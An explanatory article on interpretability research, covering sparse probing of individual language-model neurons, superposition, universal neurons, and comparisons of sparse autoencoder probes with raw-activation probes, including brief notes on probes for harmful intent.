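An L1 penalty accounts for such overlaps because it scores all the neurons within one probe. The researcher trains a probe on many neurons and adds λ·Σ|wⱼ| to the loss, which pushes many weights to exactly zero. The researcher then keeps the neurons with the largest remaining weights. In *Sparse Classification*, Bertsimas, Pauphilet and Van Parys (2017) found that this method kept irrelevant features however many examples it had when the number of features was tuned for accuracy. When they fixed the number at the correct value, the method found the right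 features given enough data. A k-sparse probe fixes the number in advance, so their criticism applies less to it.

Gurnee and colleagues propose adaptive thresholding, which fits a probe to many neurons, drops those with the smallest weights, and refits the probe to the rest, repeating until one neuron remains. Refitting matters because a neuron's weight can change a lot once its near-duplicates are gone. One run also produces a probe for each value of k, the number of neurons kept, along the way, which makes it convenient to study how performance depends on k.

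Optimal sparse probing uses an algorithm from Bertsimas and colleagues to find the best subset of neurons and prove that it is the best without trying every subset. Let c(s) be the lowest loss, including a penalty on large weights, that a probe can reach with the subset s. If neurons can be partly in a subset, c is convex, so a plane that touches it at one point lies on or below it everywhere. The algorithm starts with one subset and computes c and the touching plane there. The plane gives a lower limit on the loss of every other subset. The algorithm then moves to the subset with the lowest limit, computes its true loss, adds another plane, and repeats. The limits rise as planes accumulate. Once the lowest limit reaches the lowest loss found so far, no untried subset can do better. In Bertsimas and colleagues' tests, the algorithm found the best subset quickly and spent much of its time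 proving that it was the best.

Gurnee and colleagues compared these methods by F1, a score between 0 and 1 that accounts for both missed positives and false alarms. The table gives averages over models and properties, using the best layer for each.

| Method | F1, k = 1 | F1, k = 3 | F1, k = 8 | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.663 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.867 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
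| F-statistic | 0.832 | 0.867 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.863 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| L1 weights | 0.818 | 0.871 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.876 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

For picking a single neuron, the mean difference works as well as any other method and takes a fraction of a second. Eight random neurons reach 0.755, so a similar score is little evidence that the selected neurons are the right ones.

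A provably optimal method can come second at k = 8 because the proof only covers the training loss at one fixed penalty on large weights, while the table reports F1 on new texts. Gurnee and colleagues also stopped the solver after 60 seconds, a limit it often reached for larger k, so many of those subsets were not proven optimal. To save time, they only gave it the 50 neurons with the largest mean differences. That leaves 19,600 sets of three, few enough to try one by one, but a neuron like C in the example above might not be among the 50.

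### Choosing the examples

Random words make poor negative examples for a politician probe because they are too unlike politicians' names, but negatives can also be too similar. If every example is a person's name, a neuron that fires on all political content, including "The Democratic Party", will still separate politicians from other people. A better set would include names of people who are not politicians, political text without people's names, and ordinary text.

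For compound words, Gurnee and colleagues could systematically choose negative examples that closely resembled the positive ones. For each compound, they collected 2,000 passages ending in the whole phrase, 4,000 ending in its first word followed by something else, and 4,000 ending in its second word preceded by something else. A neuron that responds to "security" whatever word comes before it fails on the last group. For facts about people, they read activations only at the surname, because a first name reveals a lot about gender. They also used each name at most three times so that the probe couldn't succeed by recognising a few celebrities.

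No single token carries the label for a property of a whole passage, such as its language, so Gurnee and colleagues averaged each neuron's values over the passage and classified the averages. If a fifth of the tokens are nouns, a neuron that outputs 5 on nouns and 0 elsewhere has the same average as one that outputs 1 on every token. To tell such neurons apart, they then recorded the selected neurons' values token by token.

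### Precision, recall and F1

Recall is the share of positive examples that the probe detects, TP/(TP + FN), and precision is the share of its detections that are correct, TP/(TP + FP), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low.

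Suppose a neuron fires on 95 of the 100 French tokens in a text and on 300 other tokens. Its recall is 0.95, its precision is 95/395 ≈ 0.24, and its F1 is 0.38. Accuracy would hide the low precision. If the text has 10,000 tokens, the neuron classifies 97% of them correctly, though a probe that always predicted "not French" would get 99%.

High recall with low precision suggests that the neuron responds to something broader than French, or that it is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated features. The scores can't distinguish these cases, so somebody has to look at the 300 other tokens. If most are Italian and Spanish, it may be a neuron for Romance languages. If they are a mixture of dates, chemical names and Python code, it is probably polysemantic. High precision with low recall suggests that the neuron responds to something narrower, such as French nouns. Real neurons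 often don't fit these categories. For example, one neuron in Pythia-6.9B fired on every passive verb, but also on neighbouring prepositions.

Precision also depends on how many negatives the researcher includes. If the test set had only a tenth as many non-French tokens, the same neuron would fire on about 30 of them, and its F1 would rise from 0.38 to 0.84. Gurnee and colleagues had this problem with a neuron for the titles of scientific papers. Its F1 was above 0.95 on their dataset, but they found that fewer than half of its activations were on paper titles. The rest were on section titles, which are too rare among random non-title tokens to affect the score much.

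The AUROC doesn't depend on the ratio of positives to negatives, but it can be just as misleading for rare features. Shabalin and Piotrowski probed for 1,500 two-word phrases, and the selected neurons reached a mean AUROC of 0.988. If a phrase occurs once in 100,000 tokens, an AUROC of 0.988 means that about 1,200 other tokens score higher on average. The text that activated each selected neuron most strongly almost never contained the phrase. A neuron can therefore help detect a phrase without representing that phrase in particular.

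Increasing k raises a similar ambiguity. If one neuron detects athletes poorly and five detect them well, the model may store the feature in superposition, representing more features than it has neurons and spreading this one across several polysemantic neurons. Or it may have a separate neuron for each of five sports. Checking which neurons fire together helps tell these cases apart, because in the second case a footballer should activate only the football neuron. It doesn't help with a feature such as "living female footballer", because a probe could detect this by combining separate neurons for being alive, being female and playing football, which would all fire together.

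### Good probes and good rankings

Before sparse probing, researchers often ranked neurons with a probe and then judged the ranking by how well the same probe did on the top k neurons. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) object that this confuses the quality of the ranking with that of the probe. They paired two kinds of probe with several rankings, including random and reversed ones, and tested grammatical properties, such as tense and gender, in nine languages and three layers of multilingual BERT. They use "neuron" for any of the 768 coordinates of a layer's output, which is looser than Gurnee and colleagues' use.

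In just over half of 156 cases, one probe did better with a random or reversed ranking of neurons than the other did with its own ranking. Sometimes the better probe had memorised which words go with which label. In other cases, the other probe was designed for normally distributed neuron values, but the actual values were not normally distributed.

Gurnee and colleagues avoid part of this problem by fitting the same kind of probe after every selection method, so that differences in score come from the choice of neurons. If the solver finishes, the optimality guarantee also rules out a poor choice among the candidate neurons as the cause of a poor fit to the training data. But a proof that a subset is best for classification does not show that the model uses those neurons, which is Antverg and Belinkov's other objection.

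To test whether the model uses the top-ranked neurons, they shifted those neurons from their average for one label toward their average for another, and checked whether the model's word changed only in the intended way, for example from "makes" to "made". For Spanish gender, shifting 50 neurons in an early layer produced the intended change in 37% of cases, while setting 50 neurons to zero never did. The mean-difference ranking usually did best on this test, although it had done worse than the other two at classification. The test may favour this ranking somewhat, because each neuron is shifted in proportion to its difference in means, and the ranking picks neurons with large differences.

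The search for the smallest probe can also miss neurons that the model uses. In the example with A, B and C, the best pair leaves out B because it adds nothing to the classification once A is included. Gurnee and colleagues suggest removing the neurons already found and searching again until the scores drop.

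## What did the sparse probing case studies find?

Gurnee and colleagues probed for more than 100 properties of ten kinds: the language of a text, its programming language, the collection it came from, parts of speech, grammatical dependencies, word forms such as tense, plain features such as capital letters, compound words, LaTeX markup, and facts about people. The smallest of the seven Pythia models has 12,288 neurons, and the largest, with 6.9 billion parameters, has 524,288. All seven learned from the same text in the same order. They were small models even in 2023, but Gurnee and colleagues expected their basic findings to hold for much larger models such as GPT-4.

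### Compound words and superposition

A Pythia model receives "social security" as two tokens, although the phrase means something different from its parts. Single words can also be split, as when "Harvard" without a leading space becomes "Har" and "vard". Early layers therefore probably have to combine tokens into meaningful units, and there are far more such units than neurons. Gurnee and colleagues chose 21 compound words to study how the models represent so many units with fewer neurons.

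Many single neurons detected a two-word phrase almost perfectly on the probe data, which contrasted each phrase with passages containing only one of its words. But on 300 million tokens of ordinary text, the same neurons fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One neuron in an early layer of the 70-million-parameter model fired on both "prime factors" and "International Coven". When Gurnee and colleagues ran the model on 10 billion tokens, 16 of the 20 examples that activated this neuron most strongly were German words beginning with "Schönhe". Anyone who read only those 20 examples would conclude that the neuron detects a fragment of German.

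Three neurons in one layer fired on "social security" and mostly stayed inactive when only one of the two words appeared. Each neuron was polysemantic, and some unrelated phrases activated it more strongly than "social security" did. But the sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from all the other token combinations that Gurnee and colleagues observed.

In an invented example, three neurons each output 2 on "social security". The first also outputs 3 on "prime factors", the second 3 on "blood pressure" and the third 3 on "credit card", and each outputs 0 on the other two phrases. No single neuron can identify "social security" with a threshold, because each is more active on a wrong phrase. But the sum of the three is 6 on "social security" and 3 on each of the other phrases, so a threshold of 4.5 on the sum makes no mistakes.

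This is superposition, in which the model represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of shared neurons. Suppose each phrase activates a different set of three neurons out of 100, and each active neuron outputs 2. When a phrase is present, its three neurons add up to 6. Any other phrase activates at most two of those three, so they add up to 4 or less. There are 161,700 possible sets of three, so in principle 100 neurons could distinguish that many phrases.

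The scheme depends on phrases being mutually exclusive. A token can't end both "social security" and "credit card", for example. If two phrases could occur at the same token, one might activate two of a third phrase's three neurons and the other might activate the remaining one, so the sum would be 6 even though the third phrase was absent. It also helps that a phrase is either present or absent. If a property came in degrees, a small amount of it would look the same as interference from something else.

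Gurnee and colleagues argue that there are more features than neurons, though they did not count the features. They point out that GPT-3 has about 5 million neurons and probably has information about more than 5 million people. Polysemantic neurons would not be enough evidence, because a model with exactly as many features as neurons could spread each feature over several neurons. However, single neurons detected the compound words better than random combinations of neurons did, which would be surprising if the features were not aligned with neurons at all.

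### Weights in the early layers

Gurnee and colleagues also looked for signs of superposition in the weights. They started from an idealised case in which n features, only one of them present at a time, share two dimensions. The features sit at equal distances around a circle of radius α. To recover a feature, the network multiplies the stored point by that feature's own position, adds a bias b, and replaces negative results with zero. The result should be 1 for the feature that is present and 0 for the rest:

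α² + b = 1 and α² cos(2π/n) + b = 0.

Solving these gives α² = 1/(1 − cos(2π/n)) and b = 1 − α². The weights have length 1.2 and the bias is −0.45 for five features, compared with 4.5 and −19.4 for 20 features. Representing more features thus takes larger weights and a more negative bias, which cancels the interference from neighbouring features.

Gurnee and colleagues multiplied each neuron's bias in the Pythia models by the length of its input weight vector. The early layers stood out as the construction predicts, and the researchers conclude that roughly the first quarter of the layers uses much more superposition than the rest. They acknowledge that other causes could produce the same pattern, and that the construction describes storage in the residual stream more than computation by neurons.

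A later paper, *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024), gives another reason for doubt. It found that neurons that seem to respond to a single feature typically have large weights and strongly negative biases. This doesn't contradict the earlier finding, because the paper compared neurons within a layer and not across layers. But a neuron that fires sharply on only a few tokens may need such weights and biases whether it detects one phrase or many.

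### Neurons for French, Go and patents

Gurnee and colleagues expected to find monosemantic neurons for contexts such as French text, because superposition should work less well for them. Such a context holds for a whole passage, alongside many other properties, and the model has to infer it from many small clues. It is also useful enough to justify a dedicated neuron. The researchers found neurons that fired almost only in French text, in code written in Go, or in documents from the US patent office. Many programming languages use the keyword "return", but one neuron in Pythia-1B fired on it only in Go code. Such neurons may help a model work out what an ambiguous token means.

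To test whether the models used these neurons, Gurnee and colleagues ablated them one at a time by fixing the neuron's value at 0 on every token. They then measured the loss, which is higher when the model predicts the next token worse. The loss rose clearly in the neuron's own context and hardly changed elsewhere.

Ablating one neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% in the 70-million-parameter model but by only 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, which has about 43 times as many neurons. The larger model may have other neurons that serve much the same function, or it may rely on more specialised features of French. Ablating one neuron can't distinguish between these explanations.

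Ablation was even less successful with facts about people. Gurnee and colleagues had found single neurons that tracked a person's gender or occupation, or whether the person was alive. Ablating these neurons had very little effect when they prompted the models to classify people by these properties. The model may have computed the fact before it reached those neurons, or other neurons may have compensated.

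### Why one meaning is so hard to prove

Gurnee and colleagues say that the context neurons appear to be monosemantic but that proving it is extremely difficult, because someone would first have to decide what counts as French. The French neuron also fires on French names in English text, and many code neurons don't fire on comments inside code. These cases may be errors, or the model's categories may differ slightly from ours.

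Even with a clear definition, a rare second meaning could go unnoticed. Suppose a neuron fires on French text, which makes up 1% of tokens, and also on a chemical term that occurs once in 10 million tokens. In a sample of 300 million tokens, it would fire about 3 million times on French and 30 times on the chemical term. Those 30 would not be visible in an average or histogram, and they would appear among the neuron's strongest activations only if the term activated it more strongly than French did. Gurnee and colleagues suggest looking at the strongest activations within kinds of text where French is unlikely, but nobody can do this for every kind of text.

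It is also hard to prove that a neuron has several meanings. One method is to collect the texts that activate the neuron and group them by similarity. *NeuronScope* (2026) does this for a neuron in the fifth layer of Llama-3.1-8B and finds several well-separated groups. But a neuron that fires on knives, forks and spoons could also produce three groups, even though most people would say it has one meaning, cutlery. Gurnee and colleagues note that there is no formal test of whether groups share a meaning, so the line between a broad neuron and a polysemantic one is partly a matter of judgement.

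### How neurons change with scale

To study the effect of model size, Gurnee and colleagues trained probes that used from one to 256 neurons and compared the best layer of each model. On average, larger models represented features with fewer neurons. This was clearest for programming languages and facts about people. Results for parts of speech and compound words changed surprisingly little with size, and some of the simplest text features seemed to take fewer neurons in the smallest models.

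The researchers suspect that two processes have opposite effects. The first is that models learn features roughly in order of how much each improves prediction. Parts of speech help with nearly all text, so even the smallest model learns them. A person's occupation matters much less often, and only a larger model has the capacity to dedicate a neuron to it.

In the other process, splitting, a small model may have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a larger model has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and internet posts written in capitals for emphasis. A probe for capital letters then needs several neurons in the larger model, so it looks less sparse even though the larger model represents capital letters in more detail.

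Both processes are plausible, but the probes don't show a neuron splitting. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that future work could test this by predicting a broad neuron's value from the sum of a few narrower ones. Some features also gained or lost a good neuron from one model size to the next without any clear pattern. Some of this could be chance, since there was only one trained model of each size.

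### Athletes, titles and falsehoods

Sparse probes also found neurons that distinguished players of one sport from players of four others. When Gurnee and colleagues computed each neuron's average value for every token in the vocabulary, they found that most of these neurons responded to many words related to the sport, including its players' names. The exception was the ice hockey neuron, which seemed to respond to Canada. The other examples in the dataset were also athletes, presumably few of them Canadian, so the probe could hardly distinguish hockey from Canada. The paper-title neuron, which had an F1 above 0.95, was misleading for the same reason.

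As a separate check, multiplying a neuron's output weights by the matrix that produces the model's final token scores shows approximately which next tokens the neuron makes more or less likely. Gurnee and colleagues did this for neurons that fired on punctuation at the end of a sentence. The neurons raised the scores of most capitalised words, especially sentence openers such as "Finally" and "However", and lowered those of most lowercase words. The lowercase words they raised included "amazon" and "wordpress", so these neurons probably also help predict web addresses, where a full stop doesn't end a sentence.

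A probe that needs several neurons may just be combining simpler features, such as being alive and being female. The "social security" neurons are better evidence of superposition because each of the three responds both to the whole phrase and to unrelated phrases.

Gurnee and colleagues found no small set of neurons for falsehood. They gave the models factual sentences with true and false endings, and sparse probes did poorly at telling the two kinds of ending apart. Accuracy kept rising until the probes used about 1,024 neurons, when it reached 90% in the best layer. They suspect that even that probe detected unexpected endings rather than false ones.

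### Neurons that recur across training runs

All these neurons came from single training runs, so another run might have produced different ones. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 models of two sizes, with five models of each size that differed only in their random seed. For every neuron in one model, they searched each of the other models for the neuron whose values correlated with it most strongly over 100 million tokens. From that correlation, they subtracted the highest one found after randomly mixing the other model's neurons. They called a neuron universal if the average difference was above 0.5.

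Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium counted as universal. The share was 4.16% in GPT-2 small and 1.26% in Pythia-160M. Most of the universal neurons had a clear interpretation. Some fired on a particular word, some when the previous token contained a comma, and others in medical text or on places in Canada. For 18 of the 26 letters, a neuron fired on the letter itself and more weakly on tokens beginning with it.

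This supports the claim that some neurons have a recognisable meaning, but suggests that only a small minority do. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues conclude that single neurons are the wrong unit for studying most of what a network does. The figures don't quite establish that, because the threshold of 0.5 is arbitrary and a neuron without a counterpart in other models may still have a clear meaning in its own.

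They also found neurons that are easier to understand from their effects than from the text that activates them. Raising the value of one neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 medium made the model less certain about the next token but hardly changed the correct token's rank. Other neurons, mostly near the end of the model, made a group of related tokens less likely. A probe for properties of the input could easily miss such neurons.

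Many universal neurons had near-duplicates in the same model, and 105 neurons responded to the marker at the start of a text. Judging by their weights, few were exact copies. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues think the duplicates may differ on rare features, or may detect the same feature with different errors, which partly cancel out when the model adds their outputs. Either would help explain why removing one neuron often has so little effect.

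*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) followed five GPT-2 small models through training. On average, 4.74% of neurons were universal a quarter of the way through training and 5.71% were at three quarters. Over 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. Zeroing all the universal neurons changed the models' predictions substantially, while zeroing all the others reportedly changed them very little. If so, GPT-2 small could make nearly the same predictions without about 95% of its MLP neurons, a claim that needs replication. The universal neurons in the first layer mattered far more than those in any other layer, so the effect of zeroing all the universal neurons may come largely from that layer.

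### Groups of neurons in larger models

Work on larger models has mostly moved from single neurons to small groups. Arora and colleagues found that about 100 MLP neurons were enough to control whether a model matched verbs to their subjects. They also found small sets of neurons for intermediate steps in chains of facts, such as identifying a city's state before naming that state's capital. Steering those neurons changed the model's answer.

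Sparse probes have found small groups too, but the choice of neurons can be rather arbitrary. *H-Neurons* (2025) used them to identify neurons associated with hallucination in models as large as Llama-3.3-70B. Classifiers built on these neurons were often more than 10 percentage points more accurate than classifiers built on random ones. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B with three sets of questions. A probe using eight of the model's 348,160 neurons detected hallucinated answers to biomedical questions with an AUROC of 0.974, but a probe using four neurons reached only 0.628 on general web questions.

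Across the three sets, 19 of the 22 selected neurons had an absolute correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the probe had left out. Refitting the probe on resampled data often changed which neurons it selected, and a probe that spread its weight over correlated neurons had mostly different neurons at the top of its ranking. The selected neurons work as detectors, but many others might have worked equally well.

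The causal evidence from this experiment is weaker than Cavus and colleagues suggest. Switching off nine selected neurons lowered the share of correct trivia answers from 49.6% to 47.2%. They report this drop as statistically significant, but switching off random neurons from the same layers also lowered the share, to 48.2%. It is also odd that switching off neurons associated with hallucination made correct answers less common.

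*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) shows redundancy most clearly. The researchers ran Llama-3.1-8B on 10 million prompts, estimated which neurons most influenced each prediction, and grouped those that often appeared together, rather than starting from a labelled property. One group of six neurons, spread over six layers, makes words beginning with a vowel more likely after "an".

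They measured the effect of removing neurons by KL divergence, which is 0 if the predicted probabilities stay the same and grows as they change. On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", removing all six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. They then kept those six, along with four others that ranked among the most influential neurons on more than 20% of prompts, and removed the rest of the MLP neurons in those layers, about 86,000. The median divergence was only 0.053.

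Shilov and colleagues took 100 prompts where the group passed both tests, kept the other neurons switched off, and removed members of the group in every combination. With all six in place, the mean divergence was 0.06. Removing any single member, even the strongest, left it at 0.07 or below. Removing the strongest and one other raised it to 0.65, and also removing a particular third raised it to 2.20. Someone who ablated these neurons one at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered. The 0.2% rise in loss in Pythia-6.9B is therefore poor evidence of how much that model depends on its French neurons as a group.

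Some groups of neurons have no redundancy. In one group that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the mean divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

Groups of at most 128 neurons accounted for the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. Of the groups that Shilov and colleagues classified, most complete common phrases or make particular tokens less likely, and only 3.7% retrieve or compute something. The other 89.7% of prompts may depend on many neurons at once, or the search may have missed the right groups. The search examined only the last token of each prompt, so it could not find groups that work across several tokens.

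Shilov and colleagues also cite a proposal by Nick Cammarata (2026) that much apparent polysemanticity comes from neurons generalising across related patterns. If he is right, some neurons that look polysemantic have a single meaning that nobody has recognised yet. This seems implausible for a neuron that fires on both "prime factors" and "Schönhe", but more plausible for many less extreme cases.

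## Do sparse autoencoder features make better probes than raw activations?

In the broadest comparisons so far, ordinary linear probes on raw activations have done at least as well as probes on sparse autoencoder features. Single neurons often make poor probes because superposition leaves many of them responding to several unrelated features. Researchers train sparse autoencoders to undo this by giving each feature its own unit. If that worked, a probe could use a few units instead of thousands of coordinates, so it should need fewer training examples, pick up fewer quirks of the training texts, and be easier to interpret.

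### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which turns an activation a into a long list of unit values f, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from them:

f = σ(W_enc·a + b_enc)

â = W_dec·f + b_dec

The function σ sets negative values to zero. Each column of W_dec is a direction in activation space, so â is a sum of these directions, each multiplied by its unit's value. In a common version, training minimises ‖a − â‖² + λ·Σfⱼ. The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second pushes most unit values to zero. Other versions limit the number of active units directly.

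Training a sparse autoencoder needs no labels. Afterwards, people work out what a unit means from the texts that activate it, or have a language model describe those texts. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) extracted many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer this way in *Towards Monosemanticity*.

An autoencoder, like a later layer of a network, can't add information about a text, so it can only improve probes by making the existing information easier to use.

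### A test on 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for this advantage in 113 yes-or-no tasks. The tasks included identifying front-page headlines, grammatical sentences and many of Gurnee and colleagues' compound words. They recorded activations at the last token in layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, where raw probes did best. For the autoencoder probes, they used autoencoders with about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million units. They selected the 16 or 128 units whose mean activations differed most between the classes and fitted a logistic regression with an L1 penalty.

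Kantamneni and colleagues used five baselines on the raw activations: logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. To compare these fairly with autoencoder probes, they simulated a practitioner who picks the method with the highest AUROC on validation data for each task, then measures its AUROC on test data. They did this with the baselines alone and again with the autoencoder probes added. With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, the practitioner picked an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test AUROC was slightly lower than with the baselines alone.

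Plentiful data leaves little room for improvement, so they also tried four harder conditions:

- **Little data:** between 2 and 1,024 training examples.
- **Class imbalance:** between 5% and 95% positive examples.
- **Label noise:** up to half of the training labels flipped.
- **Shifted test data:** eight tasks with altered test texts, such as translations, or cartoon characters in place of historical figures.

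Adding autoencoder probes did not improve results on average at any level of data scarcity or class imbalance. In the other two conditions, the validation data don't resemble the test data, so Kantamneni and colleagues compared one autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression, which did better on average in both conditions.

The simulated choice may slightly disadvantage autoencoders, since each extra probe is another chance to pick one that does well only on the validation data. However, the baselines also did better when the researchers compared the best probes of each kind directly. Results on Llama-3.1-8B were similar, although the researchers did not repeat the shifted tests on that model. Eight autoencoder designs from 2023 and 2024 showed a slight upward trend that was not statistically significant.

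A readable unit can fail on the shifted tests. One unit detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it did not fire on the French phrase. Performance fell mostly because the relevant units were too narrow, so removing units whose descriptions seemed irrelevant to the task recovered little of the lost performance.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind got a similar result on a task closer to practical monitoring. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' prompts and tested them on new kinds of prompts. Linear probes on the raw activations were nearly perfect, even on the new kinds. Probes on a single autoencoder unit could not fit even the training data. Probes on about 20 units did well on familiar kinds of prompts but clearly worse on new ones. Training the autoencoder further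 on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe on the reconstruction â also did worse than one on the raw activations a, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded relevant information.

In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) point out that earlier tests on imbalanced data went no lower than 5% positive examples, whereas a developer might have only a few confirmed cases of misbehaviour. They trained several kinds of probe, including autoencoder probes, on 1 to 10 spam emails and 1,750 ordinary ones. Probes using an autoencoder with 262,000 units did worse than those using one with 16,000 units, more of which were active at a time. This fits Kantamneni and colleagues' finding that autoencoders with more active units make better probes, while the total number of units hardly matters.

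### How the baseline decides the answer

The best-known positive result comes from Anthropic's *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (October 2024), in which Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained probes to separate harmful from harmless prompts about biology. The probes used each unit's highest value anywhere in the prompt. On synthetic prompts, probes trained on autoencoder features matched or slightly beat those trained on raw activations, but the raw-activation probes did slightly better on a dataset labelled "human". On synthetic prompts translated into other languages or encodings, the autoencoder probe reached an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for raw activations. The researchers describe the work as preliminary. It covers one topic, and they had trained the autoencoder on extra biology text.

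Kantamneni and colleagues suspected that the baseline was too weak, because it also took the highest value of each coordinate across the prompt. That makes sense for a unit, whose maximum shows whether its feature occurred anywhere. It makes much less sense for the residual stream, where a single coordinate need not mean anything and the maxima of different coordinates can come from different tokens. They therefore gave the raw activations a better way to use the whole prompt:

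score = Σₜ softmaxₜ(xₜ·q) · (xₜ·v)

Here xₜ is the activation at token t. The probe learns a direction q that determines how much each token counts, and a direction v for the property.

| Autoencoder probe | Raw-activation baseline | Tasks the autoencoder probe won |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Highest value over all tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Either, chosen on validation data | Last token or weighted tokens, chosen on validation data | 8.7% |

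In the second row, the autoencoder probe uses the whole text while the baseline uses only its last token. More than half of the autoencoder probe's wins disappear when the baseline can use the whole text too, so much of the gain comes from the extra tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues say they ran the whole-text tests on 60 tasks, but the percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46, so each percentage depends on only a few tasks.

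The lead researchers, Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels, originally titled a post "SAE Probing: What is it good for? Absolutely something!" They later added a correction saying that their results had become substantially more negative.

Other positive results may have different explanations. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, agrees that the baseline mattered in this experiment, but notes that studies also differ in their classifiers, units and ways of combining tokens. For example, Gallifant and others (2025) reduced each unit to on or off and reported an advantage for autoencoders. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried reducing units to on or off, their autoencoder probes got worse.

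### Feature absorption

A unit can also fail to fire on examples that clearly have the feature it seems to represent. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, trace this to the sparsity penalty. Some features imply others. For example, the word "short" starts with S. A readable dictionary would have one unit for "starts with S" and one for "short", and both would fire on "short".

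Let p be the direction for "starts with S" and c the direction for "short", each of length 1 and at right angles. The activation on "short" is then p + c. If separate units represent p and c, each has the value 1 and the penalty is 2λ. A single unit with the direction (p + c)/√2 can reconstruct the same activation with the value √2, which reduces the penalty to about 1.41λ. Both reconstructions are perfect, so training favours the one with the lower penalty, in which the "starts with S" unit has the value 0 on "short". Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption, because the more specific unit has absorbed the general feature.

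They reproduced it with artificial data in which a general feature was present in 25% of the inputs and a specific one in 5%, always together with the general one. The autoencoder's unit for the general feature learned to fire only when the specific feature was absent. It therefore missed a fifth of the inputs that contained the general feature, which gives a recall of 0.8 even with perfect precision. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all of them.

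The same thing happened in Gemma-2-2B. One unit detected tokens starting with S with an F1 of 0.81 but did not fire on "short". A unit for the word "short" fired instead. Its direction was only about a fifth as similar to a linear probe for S as the first unit's was, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed about as much of the S direction. Removing this unit's contribution strongly reduced the model's preference for the correct letter, but had no significant effect once the researchers had taken the S direction out of the unit. The model therefore still used the information that "short" starts with S, even though the first unit did not fire.

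A linear probe on raw activations doesn't have this problem. In the idealised example, a probe along p gives "short" a score of p·(p + c) = 1, whichever units the autoencoder uses. A probe on the "starts with S" unit gives "short" a score of 0, the same as "dog", so no threshold can separate them. Adding the "short" unit to the probe fixes that word but not other words whose units have absorbed the letter. Ordinary feature splitting is less of a problem. If one unit detects lowercase "l" and another capital "L", for example, a probe on both works well.

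Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested on language models, and none of the Gemma autoencoders matched the linear probe. Absorption was more common in autoencoders with more units and in those with fewer units active at a time. But allowing more active units made the letter units fire on too many other tokens.

Absorption is hard to notice because people usually interpret a unit from the texts where it fires most strongly, which leaves out the texts where it should have fired but didn't. Chanin and colleagues warn that this could matter for monitoring bias or deception, but their evidence comes from spelling, and it is unclear how much absorption contributed to the failures on harmful intent. Smith and colleagues think a newer design, the Matryoshka autoencoder, handles absorption substantially better.

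### Finding flaws in datasets

Readable units have been more useful for checking what a probe has learned. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues found that one of their probes treated a unit for academic formatting instructions as evidence that a prompt was harmless. Most prompts with such instructions in their synthetic data were harmless, but the instructions don't affect whether a request is dangerous. Smith and colleagues used units to find formatting differences between their harmful and harmless prompts, such as closing brackets, and removed them before comparing probes. They note that this helped the linear probes, which might otherwise have learned those differences.

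Kantamneni and colleagues found several flaws of this kind. One unit fired mainly on punctuation, but it separated human writing from ChatGPT's with an AUROC of 0.82 because the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop. Another unit identified each of three news categories with an AUROC of about 0.99, apparently from the length of the text. A third seemed to detect ungrammatical sentences, and many of the sentences it flagged in a standard grammar dataset were wrongly labelled as grammatical. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of a sample of 1,000 labels, although an earlier check by native speakers had found only 13% disagreement.

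Raw-activation probes could also find some of these flaws. When the researchers ran the raw-activation probe for ChatGPT's writing over about 2.8 million tokens of other text, it too scored punctuation highest. A raw-activation probe for grammar also exposed the wrong labels. Autoencoders still have a practical advantage because public tools already describe many of their units. They can also separate several patterns that a single probe direction would mix.

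### Sparse probing as a quality score

Researchers also use sparse probes to evaluate autoencoders. If a probe on one or a few units can detect a familiar concept, the autoencoder presumably has units dedicated to that concept. *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of tests, includes a sparse probing score based on five datasets and now has a version based on the 113 datasets used by Kantamneni and colleagues.

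In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) found that the larger version was the most reliable of the quality measures he audited. With one unit per probe, an accuracy difference of only 0.004 between two autoencoders is enough to exceed the noise from random seeds, compared with 0.035 on the five datasets. But the score was much less useful for choosing between similar designs. When Chanin trained four variants three times each, a different variant scored highest each time with 16-unit probes.

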